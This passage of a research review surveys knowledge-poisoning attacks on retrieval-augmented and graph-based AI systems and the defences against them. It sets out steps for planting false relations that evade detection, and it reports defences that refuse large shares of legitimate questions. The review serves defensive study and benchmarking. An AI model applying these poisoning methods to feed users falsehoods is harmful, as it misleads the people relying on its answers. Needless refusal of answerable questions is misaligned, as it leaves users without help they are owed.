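Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for these systems, called GRAGPoison. Their running example is the malware Stuxnet, which in their graph uses a technique called DLL injection. Questions about how to detect Stuxnet and how to mitigate it both depend on this relation, so changing it affects both. The attack has three steps:

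1. A language model breaks the target questions into steps and identifies the relations that the most questions share. The attacker needs no access to the graph.
2. The attacker writes text that replaces the relation and explains the change, for instance by stating that after a certain date Stuxnet switched to process hollowing because of an update. This avoids an open contradiction with the genuine text.
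3. The attacker adds further entities connected to the false one, which raises its degree and makes the system more likely to retrieve it.

The table gives success rates when GPT-4o writes GRAGPoison's text. Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, not just the attacker's chosen one, so the figures are not comparable with most attack success rates.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
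|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

GRAGPoison was about as successful against GraphRAG as PoisonedRAG was against ordinary RAG, and each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. In a test where the attacker knew the graph, adding three supporting entities raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. Degree therefore stops protecting a stored graph once an attacker writes enough connected text to imitate a high degree.

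*KEPo* also presents the false fact as the latest stage in a plausible history. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes the graph as a second attack surface rather than a second line of defence. It also cautions that researchers have tested each graph attack on different data and with a different definition of success, so it is unclear whether poisoning shared relations works better than planting ordinary passages under the same conditions.

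### HoG-GRAG checks one hop at a time

A false relation can leave a gap in the graph. If a planted document makes an obscure person the CEO of OpenAI, the graph may contain no birthplace for that person, and the chain stops. Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, use such gaps to detect poisoning. Their defence, HoG-GRAG, examines the part of the graph retrieved for a question before the language model answers:

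1. The system splits the question into an ordered series of simpler ones, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Where was that person born?"
2. At each hop, a small language model lists every answer that the retrieved subgraph supports. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and tells the model to include answers that other sentences contradict or negate. A planted statement that Altman no longer runs OpenAI therefore doesn't remove his name.
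3. The system flags the question if a hop has no answer (hop failure) or several (hop ambiguity).
4. To repair a flagged question, it goes through the hops again, provisionally accepts the first answer at each and saves any others. If the subgraph contains no answer, it searches the full stored graph and adds only the evidence for the answer it accepts.
5. If a hop still has no answer, the system returns to a saved alternative and discards the evidence it added after that point. If there are no alternatives, it goes back one hop and searches the full graph again.
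6. The language model that writes the final answer receives only the evidence for the completed chain.

If the last hop has several answers, no later step can rule any out, so the system picks the one whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for earlier hops.

The repair assumes that attackers can add relations but not delete genuine ones, so the true chain should still be in the graph. It needs no credibility scores and doesn't count how many sources support a claim.

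Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested HoG-GRAG on 300 poisoned questions for each combination of system and dataset, using an attack modelled on GRAGPoison. They chose questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, so its accuracy without the defence was zero. The published recovery rates work out to whole numbers of questions only if they are percentages of the flagged questions (for example, 202 of 239 for GraphRAG on HotpotQA). The fourth column of the table converts them to shares of all 300.

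| System and dataset | Poisoned questions flagged | Flagged questions recovered | All poisoned questions recovered | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 7.7% |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 6.3% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 54.0% | 9.3% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 8.0% |

With the defence in place, the system still answered 97.7% to 99.0% of clean questions correctly. The defence also worked where simpler methods failed. Rephrasing the question before retrieval left attack success at 90% or higher on the same kind of questions, and letting the model use its parametric knowledge left it above 96%. The defence added three to four calls to a small language model per question.

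Between 71% and 84% of the flagged questions had a hop failure. Detection therefore depends mostly on the false answer leaving the next hop without an answer, which attackers can partly control through the false answer they choose. One missed question was about the stadium of a bowl game that Jeff Tisdel's Nevada team had won. The planted text replaced the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl with the Rose Bowl, and the subgraph also contained a stadium for the Rose Bowl. Each hop had exactly one answer, so HoG-GRAG flagged nothing.

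The OpenAI example has the same problem, because genuine biographies supply Tim Cook's birthplace. Even if the subgraph names both men and the system flags the ambiguity, the repair accepts whichever name the model lists first. If that is Cook, the second hop succeeds and the system never returns to Altman. An attacker could choose a false answer for which all the facts needed in later hops are available.

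The tests covered only two-hop questions and took the splits into sub-questions from the datasets or an existing collection. In practice, a system would have to split each question itself, and a wrong split could cause a hop failure even without an attack.

### Separating the chain from the credibility score

HoG-GRAG recovers answers without rating the credibility of any fact, so it is unclear how much ReliableRAG's ratings contribute. Jiang and colleagues call the triples pivotal because removing triple extraction lowered exact match on HotpotQA from 53.4% to 19.3%. But the version without triples scored exactly the same as ordinary RAG with a planted document, on both measures and all three datasets. Removing the triples evidently also removed the chain and the credibility scores, so this comparison shows the effect of the whole method.

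Other tests in the paper better isolate the effect of each part. The table combines their results for Llama 3 8B with triple-based synthesis and one planted document. In versions without a chain, the model receives the 20 highest-ranked triples.

| Dataset | Chain | No credibility scores | Scores from a model | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No | 29.5% | 34.4% | 47.5% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 37.8% | 40.3% | 53.4% |
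| 2WikiMultiHopQA | No | 23.7% | 23.7% | 30.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Yes | 30.1% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| MuSiQue | No | 13.4% | 15.7% | 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 17.2% | 19.5% | 29.1% |

When a model assigns the credibility scores, building chains adds 5.9 points on HotpotQA, 6.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.8 on MuSiQue. Adding those scores to a system that already builds chains changes its results by 2.5, −0.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. Chains therefore help more than model-assigned scores, the kind an operator could use. True labels would help far more than either, adding 12 to 16 points to a system that builds chains.

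TruthfulRAG's results in the same test fit this interpretation. TruthfulRAG doesn't use credibility scores, and on every dataset it came within about two points of ReliableRAG's chain when that chain was run without them.

When a planted document is present, turning documents into triples seems to improve on ordinary RAG by 10 to 11 points, even without a chain or scores. However, ordinary RAG read only the five most similar documents, while the triples came from all the documents, so the planted document made up a smaller share of the evidence. Extraction can also garble a false claim. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a planted document says Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use Mickey Mouse as its mascot, when the character was really Donald Duck. The triple they show from it has the document's title as its subject and calls the Donald Duck story a popular misconception,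 which hardly matches the question. An attacker could probably avoid this with a suitable title and short, direct sentences.

How much the chain helps also depends on the model that selects each triple. Even with true labels, replacing Llama 3 8B in that role reduced exact match on HotpotQA from 53.4% to 28.8% with Mistral-7B and 21.2% with Gemma-7B. Gemma's scores were identical with triples and with source documents, and close to the score without retrieval. Gemma may have selected "no more triples needed" at the first step, leaving the chains empty.

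A better credibility model could improve accuracy as much as the reasoning chain does. Jiang and colleagues describe the differences between the three credibility models they tested as relatively small, but without a chain, replacing GLM-4-Flash with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised exact match on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%. That score is slightly higher than the full system's with GLM-4-Flash. They did not report results for the larger model with the chain.

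## Using evidence from outside the retrieved documents

Credibility scores and evidence graphs cannot supply an answer that the model never learned and no retrieved document contains. In that case, a system can search again, check who published each document, or compare a claim with a trusted record. This helps only if the extra evidence is harder for an attacker to write than an ordinary document.

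### Socrates-RAG searches for the disputed premise

When retrieved documents disagree, *Socrates-RAG* has a language model search for something that would be true under one answer and false under the other. Suppose the documents disagree about whether Sam Altman or Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and the planted ones say that Cook left Apple in 2024. A later Apple filing that names him as chief executive would be strong evidence against the planted story. Searching for the original question again may return more planted copies, because the attacker wrote them to match it. A search for the filing uses different words, and the attacker may have planted nothing to match them.

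The procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads the question, the current documents and any earlier searches. It picks one unresolved premise that would separate the candidate answers and writes a query about it, using distinctive names or reference numbers from the documents.
2. The system adds the top three results to the evidence.
3. The model can write one more query, which may use whatever the first search found.
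4. A further call to the model produces a short answer with citations, or "Cannot Determine".
5. A fixed rule checks the cited pages. It releases the answer only if they include an official record that states it, or one official record that leads to another together with that second record. Otherwise the system abstains.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a system that makes the right premise queries answers every question correctly, while one that only repeats or rewords the question answers none. Let $B$ be the number of queries allowed and $r$ the number of results per query (here $B = 2$ and $r = 3$). Some set of records $E^*$ must settle the answer, and it must be possible to retrieve all of $E^*$ with at most $B$ premise queries but not by repeating or rewording the question. The system must also answer correctly whenever it has $E^*$ and abstain otherwise.

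The proof is short because the conditions already contain most of the result. A more useful version allows for imperfect searching and answering. If the system answers correctly with probability $\alpha$ once it has the decisive records, and abstains without them, the difference in the share of correct answers is

$$\alpha\,(p_{\text{premise}} - p_{\text{baseline}})$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a search method finds all the decisive records. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model thinks of the right query.

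A second result is that adding coordinated planted copies cannot push the decisive record down the ranking for a premise query if every copy scores below that record. The search engine in the paper's tests mostly counts how many of the query's words a page contains. For a query of six different words, a record with five of them scores 5 and a planted page with three scores 3, however many copies the attacker writes. But an attacker who guessed the query could put all six words in three pages and fill the top three places.

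### Results against ordinary query expansion

The benchmark has 48 cases about fictional people, archives and vaults, so the model cannot answer from memory. Each case begins with four documents, including two coordinated pages that give the same false answer. The searchable collection contains three more copies of the false answer, some irrelevant pages and the official record. This record gives the answer in half of the cases. In the rest, it names an archive and a storage rule, and the system must search for that rule to find the answer.

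The main comparison was with query expansion, in which the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) wrote ordinary search queries. Both methods had the same search budget, answer prompt and release rule. RobustRAG and TrustRAG received only the four initial documents.

| Method | Correct, one record needed (of 24) | Correct, two records needed (of 24) | Wrong answers (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 24 | 21 | 0 |
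| Query expansion | 24 | 14 | 1 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| TrustRAG | 0 | 0 | 24 |

RobustRAG and TrustRAG could not have answered correctly because their documents did not contain the answer. Their results show why a further search is necessary but are not a fair measure of how well either method filters documents.

Socrates-RAG did better than query expansion on eight cases and worse on one ($p = 0.039$). In seven of the eight, its first query found the official record and its second used the archive or rule named there. Query expansion kept using broad terms and retrieved more planted copies. In smaller development tests, Socrates-RAG had almost no advantage when the initial documents already showed the reference numbers (12 of 12 cases against 11 of 12). The benefit seems limited to questions where the results of one search show what to search for next.

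Socrates-RAG assumes that the attacker cannot alter or imitate the official record, or outrank it for the premise query. The benchmark's official records are labelled "signed", but the release rule checks only the page text and does not verify signatures. Like MIRAGE's search for counter-evidence, Socrates-RAG can therefore retrieve documents the attacker has added. The planted pages in this benchmark repeated the false answer and were not optimised against Socrates-RAG.

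Both search methods made three model calls per question. Socrates-RAG generated 84% more text than query expansion and took about 25 seconds per question, compared with 16.

Abstaining is right when the documents conflict and no independent record settles the matter. The benchmark does not test this, because a decisive record was available in every case. Socrates-RAG therefore should have answered the three cases where it abstained.

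### RAGShield checks where a document came from

A digital signature makes an official record much harder to imitate. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes verifying signatures before documents enter the collection, much as software distributors sign programs so that users can detect tampering. It is intended for government agencies whose assistants answer questions about tax and benefits.

Each document arrives with a hash $h$, the name of its source $s$, a timestamp $t$ and a signature $\sigma$. The hash is a fingerprint of the text, like the ones that duplicate filters compute. The publisher computes the signature with a private key:

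$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(h \,\Vert\, s \,\Vert\, t)$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means the three items are joined together. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. RAGShield rejects documents with missing or invalid signatures. It also strips invisible text before computing the hash, and rejects a document if more than 20% of it was hidden.

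ReliabilityRAG uses search rank as a sign of reliability, whereas RAGShield gives each publisher a trust rating $\tau$. This is 1.0 for laws and official regulations, 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments. The retrieval score becomes

$$S'(Q, d) = \mathrm{Sim}(Q, d) \cdot \tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an agency page with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.56, while a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27. An attacker who copies the question's wording therefore gains little without a trusted publisher's key.

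Patil states a bound for attackers who cannot forge signatures. If a share $p$ of the collection has valid signatures, the attack success rate is at most $(1-p)$ times the rate without the defence. The bound is correctly zero when every document needs a valid signature ($p = 1$), but the proof for smaller $p$ assumes that success is proportional to the unsigned share. PoisonedRAG makes this assumption doubtful, because its attack needed only five planted texts per question in a collection of millions. An attacker who could add documents to even a small unsigned section might do almost as well as one who could add them anywhere.

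### Why a verified origin does not make a statement true

A valid signature shows that the keyholder approved the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is correct. An employee with signing rights could publish a page that lists a $15,000 tax deduction as $15,500, and it would pass every signature check. A signature also stays valid after the figures on the page go out of date.

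Patil tested these cases with 500 passages from Natural Questions, 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The table gives attack success rates. The full version of RAGShield also checks the content of new documents.

| Attack | No defence | Signature and hidden-text checks only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned document | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
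| Validly signed false document | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Validly signed and written to evade RAGShield | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

The zeros for unsigned and forged documents follow from the design, because a document that never enters the collection cannot be retrieved. The signature check made no difference when the attacker had a valid key, so the content checks provided all the protection in those cases. The test simulated the signatures.

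These checks use embeddings and do not compare the claims in documents. The one meant to detect contradictions flags a new document if its similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, which roughly means they cover the same subject in different words. A genuine amendment could easily fall in that range. Patil reports no false alarms but lists no genuine new documents in the test, so the result is little evidence of how RAGShield would treat real updates.

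The checks also skip documents already in the collection. In the last row of the table, the insider changed one number in each of 20 existing passages, for instance 1788 to 1789. Comparing each document's current hash with one stored earlier would reveal such edits, unless the insider could also approve the new version. The content checks also rely on the existing documents being sound. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of those documents were already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% were.

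RAGShield therefore depends on the attacker having neither a private key nor influence over someone who does. It adds little computing time, an estimated 6 milliseconds per document on entry and 10 per question. Getting publishers to sign their documents is harder. The US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register, but most government documents have no signature, and a system that searches the open web would have to exclude nearly everything.

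RAGShield sets minimum trust ratings for sensitive questions, at 0.8 for legal and medical ones and 0.6 for financial ones. If only a public comment answers a question about a tax deduction, the system should refuse to answer and direct the user elsewhere.

### Checking values against an authoritative table

A system can check a claim against a table of trusted values, regardless of who signed the document. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis, tries this on the UK government's guidance to the building regulations, using the graph-based system LightRAG and a benchmark of 150 questions.

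The table has 145 rows, each with a subject, a relation, a comparison, a value and a unit. One row might require certain escape stairs to be at least 800 mm wide. When LightRAG retrieves part of the graph for a question, the check matches numerical relations to rows with the same subject, relation and unit. It deletes any relation whose value breaks the rule, such as one giving a minimum width of 700 mm. Read literally, this procedure would keep a false minimum of 900 mm, since 900 is also at least 800.

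The thesis tested this check alongside two others. A provenance filter ranks passages lower if they come from documents missing from an approved list of files and hashes. A citation check uses an NLI model to test each sentence of the answer against its cited evidence, and withholds the answer if the evidence does not support it. The attack planted five passages for each of 72 questions and none for the other 78.

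| Defence | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Table of values | 16.7% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The table of values had no measurable effect, since the differences in the second row are within the variation between repeated runs. Using the table removed false relations from the graph but left the planted passages in the prompt. The attack also included false claims that provisions applied in different circumstances, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers.

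Even against a simpler attack, the check could work only for values in the table. The table covered about half of the questions, and many explanations, lists and general rules do not fit its format. A subject without an agreed set of official values could not have such a table. Where the table does contain the answer, a system could use that answer directly and ignore the disputed documents.

The method assumes that the attacker cannot edit the table. Its main drawback is that people must extract the rows by hand and update them when the rules change. If documents disagree about a value that the table does not cover, the system should abstain unless other trusted evidence shows which value is correct.

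The provenance filter kept every planted passage out of the prompt without assessing content, because none came from an approved document. Some false claims still got through because LightRAG had already used the planted documents to write its descriptions of entities and relations, which the filter does not check.

A test with a genuine amendment showed the same gap. LightRAG correctly answered 3 of 20 questions about the amendment without the document, and 17 when the document was in the system but missing from the approved list. The filter had blocked the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording usually reached the model through the graph descriptions. A graph-based system therefore needs to check documents before it builds the graph, as RAGShield's entry check would do.

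### Cordon-MAS limits what untrusted text can influence

Cordon-MAS adds no outside evidence. It controls which parts of the system can read the retrieved documents, on the principle that the model writing the answer should never see untrusted text. Yu and colleagues divide the work among four components:

- An extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims, each labelled with its source.
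- An auditor compares the claims without seeing the documents.
- A gate decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question.
- A synthesiser writes the answer from those claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim $c$ a risk score

$$R(c) = I(c)\,\big(1 - S(c)\big)$$

where $I$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim and $S$ is the share of claims about the same entity, from other documents, that agree with it. A lone false claim with $I = 0.9$ and $S = 0.1$ has a risk of 0.81, above the rejection threshold of 0.65. If coordinated planted documents raise $S$ to 0.6, the risk falls to 0.36 and the claim passes.

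With one planted document per question, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for ordinary RAG. Isolating the synthesiser from raw documents does not alone explain this difference, because the attack success rate averaged 41% when Yu and colleagues kept the isolation but removed the auditor. Reducing a document to claims removes persuasive wording and hidden instructions, but not false facts.

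Cordon-MAS relies on attackers being unable to make sources agree. When planted documents supported one another, they passed the audit 70.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that in such cases the auditor needs evidence from outside the collection, like signatures or a verified knowledge base. The system makes three to four model calls per question, takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much.

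### When abstaining is the right outcome

Cordon-MAS refused 40% of questions when there was no attack. Judging from Yu and colleagues' figures for the three datasets where they graded the answers, it answered about 56% of all questions fully correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary RAG. Outright wrong answers fell from about 19% to 3%, and the remaining answers were partly correct. That could be a good tradeoff for medical advice, where a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer, but a poor one for general search.

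Some of these refusals were not caused by doubtful evidence. Cordon-MAS refused to answer 60% of the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA, partly because its extractor reads each document separately, as RobustRAG does. In such cases, the system should combine facts across documents instead of abstaining.

A high refusal rate also does not mean that a system has recognised an attack. In the same tests, TrustRAG refused 27% of clean questions but only 12% of poisoned ones. The citation check in the construction thesis never found a contradiction in the main test, and every refusal happened because the NLI model could not confirm a sentence. LightRAG cites whole files instead of particular passages, so the model had to compare each sentence with a lot of unrelated text.

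The case for abstaining is stronger when a document claims that an official rule has changed and no trusted source confirms it. Another test in the thesis used fabricated notices of 2026 amendments, including one that lowered the required height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. LightRAG presented the false value as current in all 18 answers. It usually gave the old value too, but described it as replaced by the amendment. The system could not determine whether the notices were genuine, so it should have withheld a current value and referred the user to the official publication.

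## What the published tests measure

Two defences' scores can be compared only if both were tested on the same kind of false documents and scored by the same rule. The tests described so far often didn't meet this condition, because researchers wrote the false documents in different ways, mixed them with different amounts of genuine evidence and disagreed about what a correct answer should contain.

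### How researchers make the false documents

Most poisoning tests use planted documents like PoisonedRAG's, which can fill the whole retrieved set. RAMDocs, the dataset from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, has much milder attacks. It is built from questions about people or things that share a name. For each question, the researchers chose one to three correct answers, found one to three short web passages supporting each answer, and added up to two irrelevant passages and up to two false ones. The average question has 5.53 documents. If zero, one and two false passages were equally likely, a third of the questions would contain no false passage.

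RAMDocs also tests completeness, because a response fails if it omits any correct answer or includes a false one. With Llama 3.3 70B, only 34.4% of MADAM-RAG's responses passed, although about 69% of the individual answers in them were correct. In another test, which had no false passages, ordinary RAG's score still fell by up to 8% when one correct answer had more supporting documents than the other.

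*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model stays faithful to the documents it receives, which can be the opposite of resisting misinformation. The benchmark has about 4,900 problems. In the 1,000 that Salesforce's *FaithEval Benchmark* labels counterfactual, the document contradicts common knowledge and the model should follow it anyway, so a defence that rejected the false document would lose points. The tests of MADAM-RAG and EG-RAG instead used the problems labelled inconsistent, where the benchmark's own scoring checks whether the model reports the conflict.

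Eletter and colleagues had a model edit MIRAGE's passages, with instructions to keep 50–80% of the text, stay on topic and use a neutral tone. One edit moves the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. An NLI model can detect the contradiction if the genuine passage was also retrieved. Misleading framing should be harder to detect because it need not contradict anything. But the published example, about the hacker Kevin Mitnick, also changes the year he died and shortens his prison term from five years to three. If other passages in this category are similar, fewer passages in the test mislead by framing alone than the labels indicate.

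MIRAGE's score, F1@K, combines the share of an answer's claims that separate web evidence supports with the number of supported claims relative to a target $K$. The target is the median number of claims for that dataset. A short answer can therefore score poorly even if it is entirely true, which penalises defences that discard detail.

### Four answers to every question

An attack success rate doesn't show how a defence affects questions that nobody attacked. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) addresses this by generating four answers to each question, with and without the defence on both clean and poisoned retrieval. The attacker's target answer and the language model stay the same across all four.

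Let $r$ be the share of answers that count as giving the target. Its subscripts are $c$ or $p$ for clean or poisoned retrieval, and 0 or 1 for no defence or a defence. Under poisoned retrieval, $P$ is the share of questions on which the defence removes the target from the answer, and $J$ is the share on which it introduces the target. Then

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}, \qquad H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}$$

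$N$ is the net reduction under attack, and $H$ is the increase in target answers on clean retrieval. Comparing attack success rates with and without a defence gives $N$, but not $H$ or the number of answers that changed in each direction. Reporting only the attacks that a defence blocked gives $P$, which can make the defence look better than it is.

Dahal and Xiong used PoisonedRAG's planted passages on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, with five retrieved documents and Llama 3 8B. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and of RobustRAG's keyword aggregation, and a simple prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the target text anywhere.

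With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it in 20 others, so the number of answers containing it stayed at 60. Keyword aggregation removed it from 15 and introduced it in 15. With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG removed it from 65 answers and introduced it in one, so the number containing it fell from 96 to 32.

On clean HotpotQA retrieval, TrustRAG increased the number of answers containing the attacker's target from 17 to 29. Poisoning with one passage raised the count to 60 both with and without TrustRAG, an increase of 31 with it and 43 without it. The increase was smaller with TrustRAG only because its count on clean retrieval was higher, so judging a defence by the increase can make it look useful when it isn't.

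The result also depends on how much genuine evidence the retriever found. In the HotpotQA test with one planted passage and no defence, the retriever found none of the passages needed for the correct answer on 22 questions, and the attack succeeded on 19 of them. When the retriever found all the necessary passages, the attack succeeded on 10 of 21 questions. The attack will therefore appear stronger in a test with a weak retriever.

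### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Searching for the target text counts an attack as successful even when the response mentions the attacker's answer only to reject it. The search can also match by accident. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and if the target is "no", the search used here would count "I don't know" as a success because "know" contains "no".

Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers behind TrustRAG's result on HotpotQA with one planted passage. They confirmed 16 of the 20 removals counted by the text search, but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. By their counts, TrustRAG still caused some wrong answers, but it had a net benefit of 10 questions instead of zero.

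GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the target. Each row of the table covers 100 questions, and each cell gives the number of answers that contain the target, followed by the number that endorse it.

| Question set and planted passages | No defence | Keyword aggregation | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
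| Natural Questions, 1 | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

On Natural Questions with one planted passage, keyword aggregation ranked first under the text-search criterion and TrustRAG ranked first under the endorsement criterion. With one planted passage, the cautious prompt did worse than no defence under both criteria, so telling a model to be careful can apparently make it more likely to accept the false answer.

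The judge was uncertain about 26 of the 95 answers that people also labelled for endorsement, and it matched the human label on 64 of the other 69. TrustRAG would still rank first, with the fewest endorsements in every row, even if all its uncertain answers counted as endorsements and none of the other methods' did.

A low endorsement count also doesn't mean the answers are correct. The judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions. Exact match with a short reference answer would not have worked either, because TrustRAG's answers had a median length of 170.5 words. The test therefore leaves unknown how much accuracy TrustRAG loses on clean questions.

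### How many planted passages a test uses

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that refuse to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual. One measures the gap between scores, assuming that a planted passage matches the question much better than genuine ones. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage per HotpotQA question. When there were five, it caught none of 96, because all five retrieved documents were planted and none stood out.

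The attacks rarely depended on combining planted passages. In all 96 successful five-passage attacks on HotpotQA, at least one passage could produce the target answer alone. Adding more passages mainly pushed genuine evidence out of the retrieved set.

An attack on a multi-hop question could supply a false fact that misleads only when combined with a true one. Dahal and Xiong wrote such passages for 311 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's target answer appeared in 27 responses, but only 7 of these required both the planted passage and the genuine one, while in 17 the planted passage alone was enough. A high attack success rate on multi-hop questions is therefore weak evidence that the attack corrupted a reasoning chain.

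### The same method in different tests

In EG-RAG's tests on RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG led EG-RAG by 4.2 points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 1.5 points with each of the other two models. The results look very different in MIRAGE's tests of long answers. The table shows F1@K when half of the passages were false.

| Language model | Method | FAVA | LongFact | Biography | AlpacaFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
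| GPT-4o-mini | No retrieval | 81.20 | 86.90 | 58.99 | 76.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 55.79 | 58.24 | 42.56 | 58.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 46.77 | 66.22 | 40.47 | 45.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 64.09 | 65.48 | 58.39 | 59.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | No retrieval | 74.92 | 84.61 | 53.75 | 65.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary RAG | 47.62 | 57.13 | 26.64 | 55.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | RobustRAG | 54.31 | 69.21 | 48.14 | 61.12 |
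| Qwen3-8B | MADAM-RAG | 52.38 | 64.92 | 48.91 | 53.61 |

MADAM-RAG scored below the same model without retrieval on every dataset, and again when all the passages were false. With GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG did worse than ordinary RAG on three of the four datasets, but with Qwen3-8B it did better on all four. So the ranking of methods can depend on the language model as well as the task.

Much of the contrast with RAMDocs probably comes from what the models already knew. GPT-4o-mini did well on MIRAGE's questions without documents, so a defence could score highly by ignoring the retrieved documents. On RAMDocs it scored about 3% without documents, so ignoring them would be useless. The form of the answer matters too, since MADAM-RAG's debate suits listing several short answers. It is unclear how Eletter and colleagues adapted either method to long answers.

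Scores can differ even when two papers name the same method, dataset and model. The next table compares GPT-4o-mini's results in the paper that introduced MADAM-RAG with those Hong and colleagues report.

| Method | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG paper | FaithEval, EG-RAG paper | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG paper | RAMDocs, EG-RAG paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31.00% | 5.82% | 2.50% | 3.00% |
| Ordinary RAG | 21.00% | 25.73% | 25.00% | 22.80% |
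| AstuteRAG | 34.00% | 31.93% | 13.00% | 14.00% |
| MADAM-RAG | 38.50% | 39.33% | 28.00% | 32.40% |

On FaithEval, retrieval lowered the score by 10 points in one paper and raised it by 20 in the other. The two papers' scores without retrieval differ by too much to be chance, probably because the papers used different targets or one matched answers more strictly.

The differences on RAMDocs could be due to chance. All the MADAM-RAG paper's scores for GPT-4o-mini are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of about three points. EG-RAG scored 28.20% on RAMDocs, almost the same as MADAM-RAG's score in its original paper.

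Small errors in the code can matter more than the choice of defence. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of each response from keyword aggregation. On HotpotQA, the attack counts were 23 with one planted passage and 26 with five. With the full responses, they were 60 and 91, so the mistake had made a defence with little effect look strong. Dahal and Xiong describe their defences as adaptations of the released code, so their results don't directly contradict those in the original papers.

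### What each defence costs

The main overhead of most defences is extra calls to the language model. The table gives the number for one question with 20 retrieved documents, calculated from each method's procedure on the assumption that every document yields an answer.

| Method | Language model calls | NLI comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 0 |
| AstuteRAG | 2 | 0 |
| TrustRAG | 3 | 0 |
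| EG-RAG, $K = 3$ | 1 | Up to 253 |
| MIRAGE | 1 | Up to 424 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 21 | 0 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 21 | 190 |
| RADAR | 21 | 380 |
| MADAM-RAG, three rounds | Up to 63 | 0 |

Twenty answers form $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs, and RADAR compares each pair in both directions. NLI models are small enough to run locally, so these comparisons usually cost much less than the LLM calls. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, reaching 1,225 for 50 documents.

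The number of calls overstates the difference in computation. Each MADAM-RAG agent reads only one document, so over three rounds the agents read the retrieved text about three times, plus the instructions and summaries. The agents in one round can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the previous one. Hong and colleagues claim that EG-RAG uses far fewer tokens than debate, which is plausible given its single call, but they don't report token counts.

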